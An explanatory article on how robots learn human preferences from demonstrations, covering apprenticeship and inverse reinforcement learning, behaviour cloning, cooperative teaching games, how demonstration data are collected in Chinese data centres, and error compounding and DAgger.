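# How robots learn human preferences from demonstrations: apprenticeship learning and its successors

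## What a robot can learn by watching a person

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of machine learning in which a robot learns a task from a person's demonstration. The person either does the task herself while sensors record her or steers the robot through it, and a learning algorithm then works from the recording. The method is attractive because it doesn't require a formula or a list of rules for what counts as doing the task well, and for many everyday tasks nobody knows how to write one.

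*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as its example. A driver keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, stays away from the kerb and well away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, avoids changing lanes too often and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. These aims constantly conflict, and an experienced driver settles the conflicts without much thought. To program a car in the usual way, an engineer would have to put a number on each aim so that the car's computer could work out how much following distance to give up for how much speed. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could state those numbers with any confidence. They suggested in a footnote that what a driver really maximises may be her "personal happiness", which no one can compute from the positions and speeds of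 cars. In practice, engineers adjusted the numbers by hand until the robot behaved acceptably. Someone teaching a young adult to drive instead demonstrates while the learner watches.

### Situations, actions and rewards

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. At each moment the robot is in some situation, called a state. For a car, the state might be its lane and the positions of the cars around it. The robot takes an action, such as steering into the left lane, and a new state follows, partly by chance, since other drivers act too. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. A demonstration is the record of a trajectory produced by a person, called the demonstrator, or the expert if researchers assume she is good at the task.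 A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action in every state, including states that no demonstration contains.

A reward function scores situations. Abbeel and Ng built theirs out of features, which are measurable properties of a situation. Their driving simulator had fifteen of them: five for the car's lane (driving off the road to the left or right counted as a lane) and ten for the distance to the nearest car in that lane. Each feature has a weight, positive for what the driver seeks and negative for what she avoids, and the reward of a situation is the weighted sum. Good behaviour is behaviour with a high total over the whole trajectory:

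$$\text{total reward} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\,\bigl(w_1\phi_1(s_t) + w_2\phi_2(s_t) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s_t)\bigr)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $\phi_i(s_t)$ is the amount of feature $i$ in it, and $w_i$ is the weight of that feature. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts for a little more than a third of the same reward now. If chance affects the trajectory, the value of a policy is the average of this total over the trajectories it might produce.

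The formula depends on the judgement of two people. The designer usually chooses the features before any demonstrations, and the demonstrator's behaviour is then evidence of how she weights them. For example, a driver may slow down whenever she passes a school, but if the features cover only lanes and distances to other cars, no choice of weights can express her reason, however often she does it.

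### The coffee and the laptop

In a simpler example than driving, a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a desk. The direct route has length 1.0 but passes over a laptop, and a detour of length 1.5 avoids it. A person takes hold of the arm and guides it along the detour.

This example adapts one from *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021). The paper's simulated robot starts out minimizing only the length of its path, so it moves in a straight line, but the person would rather it not carry coffee over her laptop. In the paper, she teaches the robot by pushing its arm off course during the task. Here she shows it the whole route in advance, and the two lengths are illustrative.

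Suppose a route loses one point per unit of length and $w$ points for passing over the laptop, and the task is short enough to ignore discounting. The direct route then scores $-1.0 - w$ and the detour scores $-1.5$, so the detour is better whenever $w$ is greater than 0.5. Now suppose the designer never thought of laptops and gave the robot length as its only feature. The direct route then scores half a point higher, and under the robot's model, the detour can only be a mistake.

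A real desk gives the designer more features to choose from. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) lists eight candidate features for a coffee-carrying arm: the height of the robot's hand above the table, the tilt of the cup, and the distance from the hand to the laptop, the person, an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker pen. The accompanying prompt instructs a language model to pick out the features that matter. A feature counts only if a typical person would expect that ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable result. Choosing features is still a judgement about what people care about, but here a model makes it on behalf of an imagined typical person, who may not resemble the woman at the desk.

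### Actions, goals and performance

A robot can use the recorded detour to learn what to do, what the person wanted, or how to do as well as she did. A method can achieve one of these goals without the others.

Learning what to do is the most direct approach. The algorithm splits the recording into pairs of a situation and the action the person took in it, then trains a policy to predict the action from the situation. Researchers call this behaviour cloning. It can pick up skills that people find hard to specify; *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. But the policy includes no explanation of why the arm went where it did. If someone moves the laptop to the other side of the desk, a policy trained on the old layout may steer the cup around the laptop's old position and then carry it over the keyboard. Whether it does so depends on what other desks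 were in the training data. Retracing a recorded path is even more brittle. Abbeel and Ng pointed out that it cannot work on a highway, because the pattern of traffic is different each time.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, presents inverse reinforcement learning and behaviour cloning as the two primary approaches to imitation. In the coffee example, the robot would estimate $w$, and it could still use that estimate after the laptop moved to work out a new route that avoids it. Losey and colleagues make the same argument with tables. A robot that has learned from a person's push to carry things closer to one table will also move closer to a second one. The estimate of $w$ is uncertain,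 however. The detour shows only that $w$ exceeds 0.5, and a mild dislike of the risk would produce exactly the same movement as a strong one.

A robot can match the person's performance without resolving that uncertainty. Since the total reward is a weighted sum, two policies that accumulate the same amount of every feature earn the same total, whatever the weights are. A robot whose route has length 1.5 and stays off the laptop earns the same score as the person, whether $w$ is 0.6 or 60. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm relies on this fact. It guarantees performance close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's unstated reward function, but it does not guarantee that the robot will recover that function. In its narrow sense, "apprenticeship learning" refers to this approach. The guarantee depends on the designer's list of features, because the robot has no instruction to match anything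 the list omits.

Authors do not use these names consistently. Abbeel and Ng introduced "apprenticeship learning" as a name for the whole task of learning from an expert, with "learning by watching", "imitation learning" and "learning from demonstration" as synonyms. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) uses the term in this broad sense when it describes behaviour cloning as a traditional apprenticeship-learning technique. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) warns that researchers often treat such terms as interchangeable even though the methods behind them make different assumptions. It reserves "learning from demonstrations" for methods that turn recorded situations into a reward signal. This excludes behaviour cloning, which most people in robotics consider the plainest case of learning from a demonstration. Whether a method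 produces a reward function or only a policy is therefore a better guide to a paper's contents than its label.

### Preferences about outcome and manner

The person at the desk wants the coffee to reach the other side, and both routes achieve that. She also cares how it gets there, because she wants it kept away from her laptop.

Recent work in robotics distinguishes a task's goal from preferences about how the robot achieves it. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls these "execution preferences", such as whether a robot grasps a mug near the rim or the base, or how close it passes to an obstacle. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a preference as the relative desirability of alternatives and requires that it not change the goal. In one of its examples, a robot has to put a mug on a table while keeping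 both its hand and the mug away from a particular area. Spoken instructions tend to cover only the outcome. *TacStyle* (2026) contrasts the usual kind of command, "pick up the bottle", with a request to pick it up gently. Preferences about manner also vary between people and places, so *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) set out to learn them from each user instead of fixing one criterion for a good movement.

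Preferences about the outcome and preferences about how the robot reaches it are not sharply distinct. Li and colleagues count a user's wish to protect table surfaces among the preferences that leave the goal unchanged, although it makes the robot set the mug on a coaster and so changes where the mug ends up. The wish to keep coffee away from the laptop is also about an outcome, since it is meant to prevent a rare spill into the keyboard. The person could take the detour for years without seeing a spill that proved her right. In practice, the two kinds of preference differ in how easily an observer can check them. An observer can see at the end whether the cup arrived, but has to watch the route to know whether it went over the laptop.

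A robot can complete a task in most attempts and still follow the user's preferred style barely more often than chance. Hong and colleagues trained a policy on demonstrations labeled by style, such as a narrow or a wide detour, and then trained it further on a new task, using unlabeled demonstrations split equally between the two styles. In simulation, the resulting policy completed the new task in 88.0% of attempts and did it in the requested style in 59.4%. A robot that ignored the request would match it about half the time. On a real arm, with ten trials for each command, the policy did the task in the requested style in 52.5% of attempts. Scripts produced the simulated demonstrations, so the experiment does not measure how clearly people display their preferences.

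The word "preference" also needs care. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) uses it for a kind of feedback in which a person ranks trajectories. "Comparison" is a clearer name for that feedback, because a preference is what the person wants, and she has it before anyone asks. The woman at the desk can convey hers by guiding the arm round the laptop, pushing it aside halfway, saying a sentence, or watching two routes and picking one, but only the last of these is a comparison. A label such as "grasp low" also involves no ranking. Hong and colleagues note that it describes a style without placing it above "grasp high", and either is correct when the user requests it.

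### From early imitation to large robot models

Engineers had machines copy demonstrations well before they tried to infer goals from them. Abbeel and Ng's early examples include Pomerleau's neural network for an autonomous land vehicle (1989), Sammut and colleagues' work on learning to fly (1992), and Kuniyoshi and colleagues' work on extracting reusable task knowledge from watching a person work (1994). In 1997 Atkeson and Schaal used a reward function to make a robot arm follow a demonstrated path, but the function only penalised the arm for straying from that path. Inferring goals from behaviour has older roots in control theory, where Losey and colleagues cite a 1964 paper by Kalman. In 1998 Stuart Russell stated the general problem as finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs,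 and a model of its environment. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal and gave three algorithms for choosing among them, one of which needs only a finite set of observed trajectories. They already had two uses in mind, apprenticeship learning and the scientific study of what natural systems optimise.

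The 2004 paper connected the two lines of work by using inferred rewards to produce skilled behaviour. The largest current systems have returned to the older idea of predicting actions, with far more data. A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) trace the growth of the training data from about 130,000 recorded episodes for RT-1, a forerunner, to about 10,000 hours of remote-controlled demonstrations for π0 and 20,000 hours of video from the viewpoint of people at work for GR00T N1.7. Some developers now add reinforcement learning afterwards, but supervised training on demonstrations is still the default way to adapt such a model to a particular robot. The people who produce the data are seldom told what style to use. Hong and colleagues observe that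 the big datasets tend to contain either a single style for each task or the habits of whoever was at the controls. An operator who steers the robot round a laptop may want to protect it or may find that side more comfortable for her arm, and the recorded movement is the same in both cases.

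## Collecting the demonstrations

A recording of an operator steering a robot around a laptop shows her path but not her reasons for taking it. The equipment determines what else is missing. The recording also includes things she did not mean to demonstrate, such as the seconds she sat still before she began.

### Four ways to record a task

The woman in the coffee example took hold of the robot's arm and guided it, a method roboticists call kinaesthetic teaching. Sensors in the joints record the path, so every recorded position is one the arm can reach. She can also feel the weight of the cup and any bump through the arm. But the joint sensors cannot easily separate her push from the push of an object against the gripper. Her hands and body also appear in the camera images, but they won't be there when the robot works alone. Most people cannot guide two robot arms and their fingers at once.

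In remote operation, or teleoperation, a person moves a set of controls and the robot follows, while its cameras and joint sensors record. This keeps the person out of the camera images. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains that the data closely match what the robot can physically do because they come from the same robot that will use them. The drawback is the cost of a robot and an operator for every hour of data. Operators often cannot feel the object, which limits the delicate handling they can record. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of teleoperation data is useful for training.

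Sensors can restore some of the missing information about force. All About Industries describes an operator at a centre in Zigong, Sichuan, who wears a virtual-reality headset and uses a humanoid robot to pick up a package. The robot's fingertips measure pressure and its joints measure torque. These readings give the force the robot applied, but if the operator could not feel the package, she might have used a different force with her own hand.

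People can record demonstrations without a robot by using a handheld or worn device. Chinese companies advertise for "Universal Manipulation Interface data collectors" at around 20 yuan (about $3) an hour, according to The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data*. The job is named after a handheld gripper with a camera, and the person using it has to do the task with two jaws like the robot's. Collectors tighten screws, pick fruit and fold clothes in real factories, supermarkets and homes. But because a human arm moves the sensors, the recording may contain reaches and speeds that the robot's arm cannot reproduce.

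Video of bare hands is the cheapest kind of demonstration to record, but it differs the most from what a robot senses and does. A head-mounted camera records how the hands move and what happens to the objects, but not force or robot actions. Software therefore has to estimate the hand's position in each frame and convert the movements of five fingers into movements of a gripper's jaws. A gripper can't reproduce some movements. A person can hold a jar against her palm with three fingers and turn the lid with the other two, but a single pair of jaws can only do one or the other.

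Developers are nevertheless turning to first-person video. The vision-language-action model GR00T N1.7 learned from it, and Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, reports that robotics companies worldwide increased their collection of it in 2026. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told the site that there is not yet enough evidence that either teleoperation or first-person video can produce robots that cope with arbitrary environments. He called the idea "very unproven" but not crazy.

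None of these methods records why the person acted as she did, and asking her to explain only partly solves the problem. *Show or Tell?* (2020) used a cooperative teaching game in which teacher and learner sometimes perceived different things. This mismatch harmed teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance. Robot operators face the same mismatch when they can look around the whole room but the policy receives only a couple of small camera images.

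### How many demonstrations one task needs

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured how success grows with the number of demonstrations on one small task. A cheap robot arm had to pick up a green felt ball and put it in a basket within 30 seconds, ignoring two red balls. One operator recorded 225 demonstrations by moving a second, identical arm that the robot copied. Each lasted about 17 seconds, and the balls lay in different places each time. Cowling held 25 back and arranged the other 200 into sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200, each containing all the smaller ones.

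He then trained four policies on each set. ACT and Diffusion Policy learn the task almost from scratch. SmolVLA and π0.5 are vision-language-action models already trained on recordings from other robots. Cowling trained most of them several times with different random seeds and ran each resulting model on the same ten arrangements of the balls. The study took 1,340 attempts over 17 days. The table gives successes out of attempts for the best-performing version of each policy.

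| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
| π0.5 | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
| SmolVLA | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |

With 12 or 25 demonstrations, π0.5 did far better than ACT, but with 100, ACT did at least as well. With 12 demonstrations, ACT usually closed its gripper on empty air. With 25 or 50 it generally reached the ball but often dropped it, and with 100 it delivered nearly every ball it picked up. From 25 demonstrations on, π0.5 almost always reached the ball, and when it failed, it was usually at gripping the ball.

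The right-hand side of the table is harder to interpret than the left. Cowling gave each policy the same amount of training regardless of data set size, so a model with 200 demonstrations trained on each moment about one-seventeenth as often as a model with 12. π0.5 went through the full set only about twice. It may have stopped improving because it had reached its limit or because its training was too short, and the study cannot distinguish the two. Forty attempts also leave an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points either way, and Cowling tested π0.5 in dimmer light than ACT. He claims a large advantage for the pretrained model when data are scarce and no measurable advantage at 100 or 200 demonstrations. Even these findings may apply only to the ball-and-basket task. Cowling cites a comparison by Wang and colleagues in which π0, a close relative of π0.5, did best on a suture-following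 task with 160 demonstrations.

The training method mattered more than the number of demonstrations for every policy except ACT. Cowling first adapted π0.5 with a memory-saving technique that adjusts 0.07% of the model's weights, and the model succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts. When he instead trained all the weights in the part that produces movements, about 17% of the total, it succeeded in 130 of 200. Someone who had tried only the first technique might have recorded more demonstrations, which would not have helped.

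A hundred demonstrations of 17 seconds each come to less than half an hour of recording, but they taught the robot only one task in one place, and it was tested on arrangements within the range the demonstrations covered. Cowling cites a finding by Lin and colleagues that, for robots that must work in unfamiliar surroundings, the variety of environments and objects matters more than the number of demonstrations in each. His test also scored only the outcome. Hong and colleagues' policy finished most attempts but matched the requested style little more often than chance, which is a reason to doubt that enough demonstrations to teach a task are also enough to teach the way people want it done.

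### Whose standard the data carry

Because robots need many varied demonstrations, people are now employed to provide them. China has more than 40 state-backed robot data centres, according to eWeek's *China Opens ‘Robot Schools’ to Prepare Humanoids for Work, Home Tasks*. Beijing Municipal Government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025) describes one in Beijing with sixteen full-scale replicas of workplaces and homes, where humanoid robots practise tasks such as clearing tables and sorting rubbish. In a Shanghai data factory described in Sixth Tone's *Inside China’s Robot Training Factory*, young operators remotely guide robots through thousands of everyday tasks. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026), citing earlier reporting by Rest of World, describes hundreds of workers at one Shanghai startup who spend their days in virtual-reality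 headsets and exoskeletons.

At a centre in Hubei, a hundred robots iron, wipe tables and sort boxes thousands of times over. eWeek quotes Yang Xinyi, a project leader at Data Fusion Technology, as saying that a trainer may repeat a single action hundreds to tens of thousands of times. The people who set the task and accept or reject the recordings decide how clean a table should be, not the operator or the robot's eventual owner. If the centre counts a table as clean once the crumbs are off it, the robot will learn to stop there, even in the home of someone who also wants the sticky patch gone.

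Recording in real homes only partly closes the gap between the data and the user. Rest of World reports that the retailer JD.com and the city of Suqian plan to produce 10 million hours of training data in two years, five hundred times the amount of video used to train GR00T N1.7. Residents of a "data collection neighborhood" film themselves doing housework, and workers at a care home and a kiwifruit farm wear head cameras. JD.com eventually wants 100,000 of its employees and 500,000 outside workers to take part.

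The same report describes Gao Bo, a stay-at-home mother in Shandong who films her chores for six hours a day at 20 yuan an hour. She works in her own flat and in her own way, but she cleans so often that her recordings now show her wiping surfaces that are already clean. They contain the movements of cleaning, but little of the judgement people normally use to decide whether something is dirty enough to clean.

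Factory recordings reflect an employer's priorities. Two data suppliers in Guangdong told Rest of World that they were working with dozens of electronics and packaging factories to put head cameras and wrist sensors on assembly-line workers. Some factory owners hesitate because they fear the equipment will slow workers down. One supplier tells them that trained robots will eventually work on their lines. If so, the data would reflect the standards of the robot's user, who would be the factory owner and not the worker wearing the camera.

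### Which recordings to keep

Before a robot learns from a demonstration, engineers can judge it by whether the task succeeded, how long it took, how smooth the movement was, and how closely the demonstrator's actions match what other people do in similar situations. These measures are easy to collect, but any of them can mislead. For example, agreement between demonstrators may be high only because they all followed the same script.

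A better way to judge a recording is by how the robot behaves after training on it. Cowling found an example by accident. His operator usually waited before moving, for a median of 2.8 seconds, and the recordings included the wait. The demonstrations were good by every ordinary measure, yet Diffusion Policy models trained on them failed to start moving in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the wait from the beginning of each demonstration and trained new models, they failed to start in only 15 of 150 attempts. The most likely explanation is that the original models had learned to hold still in the starting position because the recordings showed the robot doing so. SmolVLA, which was also trained on the uncut recordings, froze in 94 of 200 attempts. ACT and π0.5 were trained on the same recordings but never froze, and Cowling cannot fully explain the difference.

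To apply this test to single demonstrations, let $J(D)$ be the success rate of a policy trained on a set of demonstrations $D$. The effect of demonstration $i$ is then

$$\Delta_i = J(D) - J(D \setminus \{i\}),$$

the success rate with it minus the success rate without it. If $\Delta_i$ is negative, the robot does better without that recording.

Nobody can directly measure each demonstration's effect on a policy's performance for a large data set, because it would take a new training run for every demonstration and the differences would be tiny. When Cowling tested the same trained model twice on the same ten arrangements, the scores differed by two successes on average. By the usual sample-size formula, reliably detecting a drop in success from 90% to 89% would take around 15,000 attempts with each policy, more than a year's work at the pace of his study. Selection methods therefore estimate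 the effect. One approach calculates how strongly each recording influenced the policy's parameters, and how those parameters affected the robot's actions in successful and failed attempts. A cruder approach uses a vision-language model to identify failed demonstrations and remove them. Some developers keep poor recordings but label them as poor, so that the policy can learn from them without imitating them.

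All of this depends on how success is defined. Suppose fifteen operators carry the coffee straight over the laptop, five take the detour, and all twenty cups arrive. A policy trained on all twenty recordings may waver between the two routes, since both begin at the same point. Dropping the five detours could well raise its success rate, even though those five operators were the only ones who had thought about the laptop. A time limit would be another reason to drop the detours, since they take 50% longer. In Cowling's test, a robot that still held the ball after 30 seconds had failed, as had one that never moved. If the designer instead counted any route over the laptop as a failure, the same procedure would keep the five and drop the fifteen. But to do that, the designer would already have to know the preference that the demonstrations were supposed to reveal.

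### Showing a task and doing it

In the methods described so far, the demonstrator simply does the task while something records her. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a person who knows a robot is learning from her should do the task differently. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she does it as well as she can by her own standards, as if no robot were there. But someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where the spare beans are or what to do about a pot left on the hot plate.

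"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models learning from demonstrations as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a range of possible reward functions and narrows it by watching her. Because the robot's reward is the human's reward, seeing her drink coffee teaches it to help her get coffee, not to get coffee for itself. Her reward also depends on what the robot does later, so she has a reason to teach it.

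The best performance of a task can be a poor lesson for a robot. Suppose a human values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1 and the robot does not know it. She first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If $\theta = 0.49$, she likes staples very slightly better, so an expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

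Whether teaching is better for her depends on the total value of both turns. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth $92(1-\theta)$ to her, while the mixed lesson and its result are worth $1 + 50 = 51$ whatever the value of $\theta$. The mixed lesson is therefore better when $\theta$ is between $41/92$ (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, $51/92$ (about 0.554). An expert acting alone would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5.

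This proves that in some games expert behaviour is not the best way to teach a robot that expects expert behaviour, but it does not show how often real tasks are like that. The example works because the robot can make far more than the human and has only a few, very different options, so a small misunderstanding on her turn leads to a large loss on its turn. A robot that will repeat a chore for years after a few minutes of demonstration is arguably in a similar position.

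Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a robot had to find its way around a grid. Each feature measured closeness to a particular point, and some points were worth visiting while others were worth avoiding. A simulated human steered for the first half of the time. Then the program put the robot down somewhere at random and let it act on what it had inferred. The teaching version of the human chose the trajectory $\tau$ that maximised

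$$\phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2 .$$

$\phi(\tau)$ is the total of each feature along the trajectory, so the first term is the reward she collects. $\phi_\theta$ is the totals the robot would expect on average from someone with her weights $\theta$, and the second term penalises a demonstration whose totals differ from these. $\eta$ sets how much reward she will give up to teach more clearly. In the illustrated case, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. The teacher visited both good areas. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot lost less reward after the teacher's demonstrations than after the expert's, and its estimates were more accurate.

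That simulation involved no real people, and its theory assumes that human and robot can agree on their strategies in advance, which the paper calls clearly infeasible in reality. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later presented a much faster way to solve such games that does not require the human to be perfectly rational. In the solutions to its larger problems, which also used simulated humans, the human taught, the robot interpreted her actions as teaching, and she ended up better off.

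### How people teach, and the risk of assuming it

People change their behaviour when they teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) recruited sixty people online to move around a grid with three possible goals. They told half of them to reach the goal and the other half to show a partner where it was. Any route that ended at the goal would have satisfied either instruction, but the second group more often chose a route that ruled out the other goals early. For the two goals where the choice of route could do this, the second group chose such a route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the first group.

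Another sixty people played a game with coloured tiles, in which each colour either was safe or carried a penalty. Those who were simply playing took efficient routes. Those who knew that a learner would see their moves wandered through several safe colours and went back and forth between them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those simply playing. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that did not account for teaching recovered the reward function more accurately from the wandering routes than from the efficient ones.

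The detours didn't lower the players' scores, because safe tiles carried no penalty, and the two groups won about the same number of points. With hot coffee, however, each extra loop is another chance to spill. Such demonstrations are also a problem for behaviour cloning, because a policy that copies actions will copy the loops. In later work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe how pauses, repetitions and exaggerations carry meaning when both sides understand that they are part of a demonstration. Cowling's robot lacked this understanding and treated a meaningless pause as part of the task.

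*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when a robot wrongly assumes that a person is teaching it. In one example, a robot trying to learn whether it may walk on the grass sees a person take the pavement, which is always allowed. If grass were allowed too, someone just going about her business would be equally likely to use either surface, but a teacher would walk on the grass to show that it was allowed. Suppose the robot starts out thinking that grass is as likely to be allowed as forbidden. If it assumes the person is going about her business, the probability that grass is allowed falls to one in three. If it assumes she is teaching, it concludes that grass is forbidden, because otherwise she would have walked on it. That conclusion is far too strong if she was not teaching.

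Milli and Dragan proved that this is the worse of the two mistakes in any game where both sides share the payoff. Let $d$ be a person who simply does the task and $t$ one who teaches, let $R_d$ and $R_t$ be the robots that expect each of them, and write $U$ for the payoff that a person and a robot earn together. From worst pairing to best,

$$U(d,R_t) \le U(d,R_d) \le U(t,R_d) \le U(t,R_t).$$

The first inequality holds because $R_d$ is by definition the best response to a doer. The second holds because teaching $R_d$ works at least as well as ignoring it, and the third because $R_t$ is the best response to a teacher. So a robot that mistakes a teacher for a doer never does worse than one that mistakes a doer for a teacher. The proof assumes that each robot responds perfectly to the person it expects and that her teaching does not make the result worse.

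They also tested the two robots on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile game. As the theorem predicts, expecting a teacher and getting a doer was significantly worse than expecting a doer and getting a teacher. More surprisingly, the robot that expected a doer also did slightly better on demonstrations from people who were trying to teach, though not significantly so. Part of the explanation is that the model of teaching described only 70.0% of these people better than the model of doing. In simulations, this mixture cut the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching to about 90%, which would still have left it ahead. People must therefore also have departed from the model in other, unidentified ways.

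Milli and Dragan constructed a case in which the model that better predicts a person's behaviour leads the robot to worse conclusions about what the person wants. They suggest making robots easier to teach instead of having them look for hidden lessons. Not looking for hidden lessons also makes sense for data from training centres, because an operator who has wiped the same table many times is probably not trying to communicate anything by doing it.

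## Copying the demonstrated actions

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's next movement from the situation she was in. It takes no account of what she wanted or whether she was trying to teach.

### From a recording to a policy

In the coffee task, a situation might consist of the camera images and the angles of the arm's joints at one moment. The policy is usually a neural network with a very large number of adjustable parameters. The algorithm gives it a recorded situation, compares its output with the recorded movement, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this over all the recordings, usually many times, looking for the policy $\pi$ that minimises

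$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \ell\bigl(\pi(s_h^i),\,a_h^i\bigr).$$

Here $s_h^i$ and $a_h^i$ are the situation and the action at step $h$ of demonstration $i$, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $H$ is the number of steps in each. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the predicted action is from what the person did. The formula has no term for the laptop, for spills, or even for whether the cup arrived.

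If the robot picks from a short list of actions, designers often use the logarithmic loss, $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability the policy gave to the recorded action. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 2.3 if it was 10%. For continuous movements, a simple loss is the squared distance between the predicted and recorded movements, but minimising it makes the policy predict the average of the recorded movements. If half the demonstrators pass the laptop on the left and half on the right, the average route goes straight over it. Many current policies therefore learn a range of possible movements. Diffusion and flow-matching policies start with random numbers and refine them in a few steps into one plausible movement, so the robot can pass on the left or the right.

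### How a small error grows

A robot's mistake changes what it sees next, whereas a program that mislabels one photograph is no more likely to mislabel the next. If the coffee arm drifts two centimetres towards the laptop, and every demonstrator kept well clear of it, the recordings don't show what to do from there, so the policy's next prediction is likely to be worse than its last. Pomerleau had this problem with his autonomous van in the 1980s. Human drivers stay near the middle of the road, so their driving contains almost no examples of how to get back from the edge.

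Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a worst-case bound from an earlier paper by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. If the learned policy $\hat\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ at a rate of $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert visits, then

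$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

With an error rate of 0.001 and 50 steps, the extra cost can be as high as $50^2 \times 0.001 = 2.5$. If errors did not compound, it would be $50 \times 0.001 = 0.05$, fifty times smaller.

The square appears because $\varepsilon$ is an average over the 50 steps, and all of the error could fall on the first one. The policy would then get the first step wrong in 5% of attempts and make no other mistakes in the situations the expert visits. If a wrong first step makes all 50 steps wrong, the expected number of mistakes is $0.05 \times 50 = 2.5$. Errors that are spread evenly do less damage. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using each prediction as the input for the next. Once it is wrong, it stays wrong until another error puts it right. With the same error rate and length,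 Kääriäinen's formula gives about 1.2 mistakes, which is half the worst case but about 25 times the figure without compounding.

The bound describes the worst case, and the total cost on most tasks should be lower. Because the total cost can never exceed $T$, the bound is also uninformative at an error rate of 0.001 once a task reaches 1,000 steps. A robot that makes 50 movements a second reaches 1,000 steps in 20 seconds.

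### Asking about the robot's own mistakes

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart in a racing game, on a track the kart could fall off. They trained a policy to choose the steering five times a second from a small image of the game. When they added more of the person's laps to the training data, the kart still fell off about as often. Most of the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from mistakes.

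DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, adds training data from the situations that a robot's own mistakes lead to. A person first demonstrates the task, and the algorithm trains a policy on the recording. The policy then controls the robot, and the person supplies the action she would have chosen in each situation it reaches. The algorithm adds these situations and actions to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the process. In a test on steering a kart, with one lap of about 1,000 images per round, the kart had almost stopped falling off the track after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. An earlier method that also used several rounds still produced about two falls per lap after twenty.

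The theory behind DAgger replaces $T^2\varepsilon$ with $uT\varepsilon$, plus a small remainder, and measures $\varepsilon$ in the situations the learned policy visits. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With the numbers used above, the bound on the extra cost is 0.05 if $u$ is 1. If an arm has drifted two centimetres, the expert can easily bring it back, so $u$ is small. If the arm spills coffee into the keyboard, the expert cannot undo the damage, so $u$ may be as large as $T$, which brings the bound back to 2.5.

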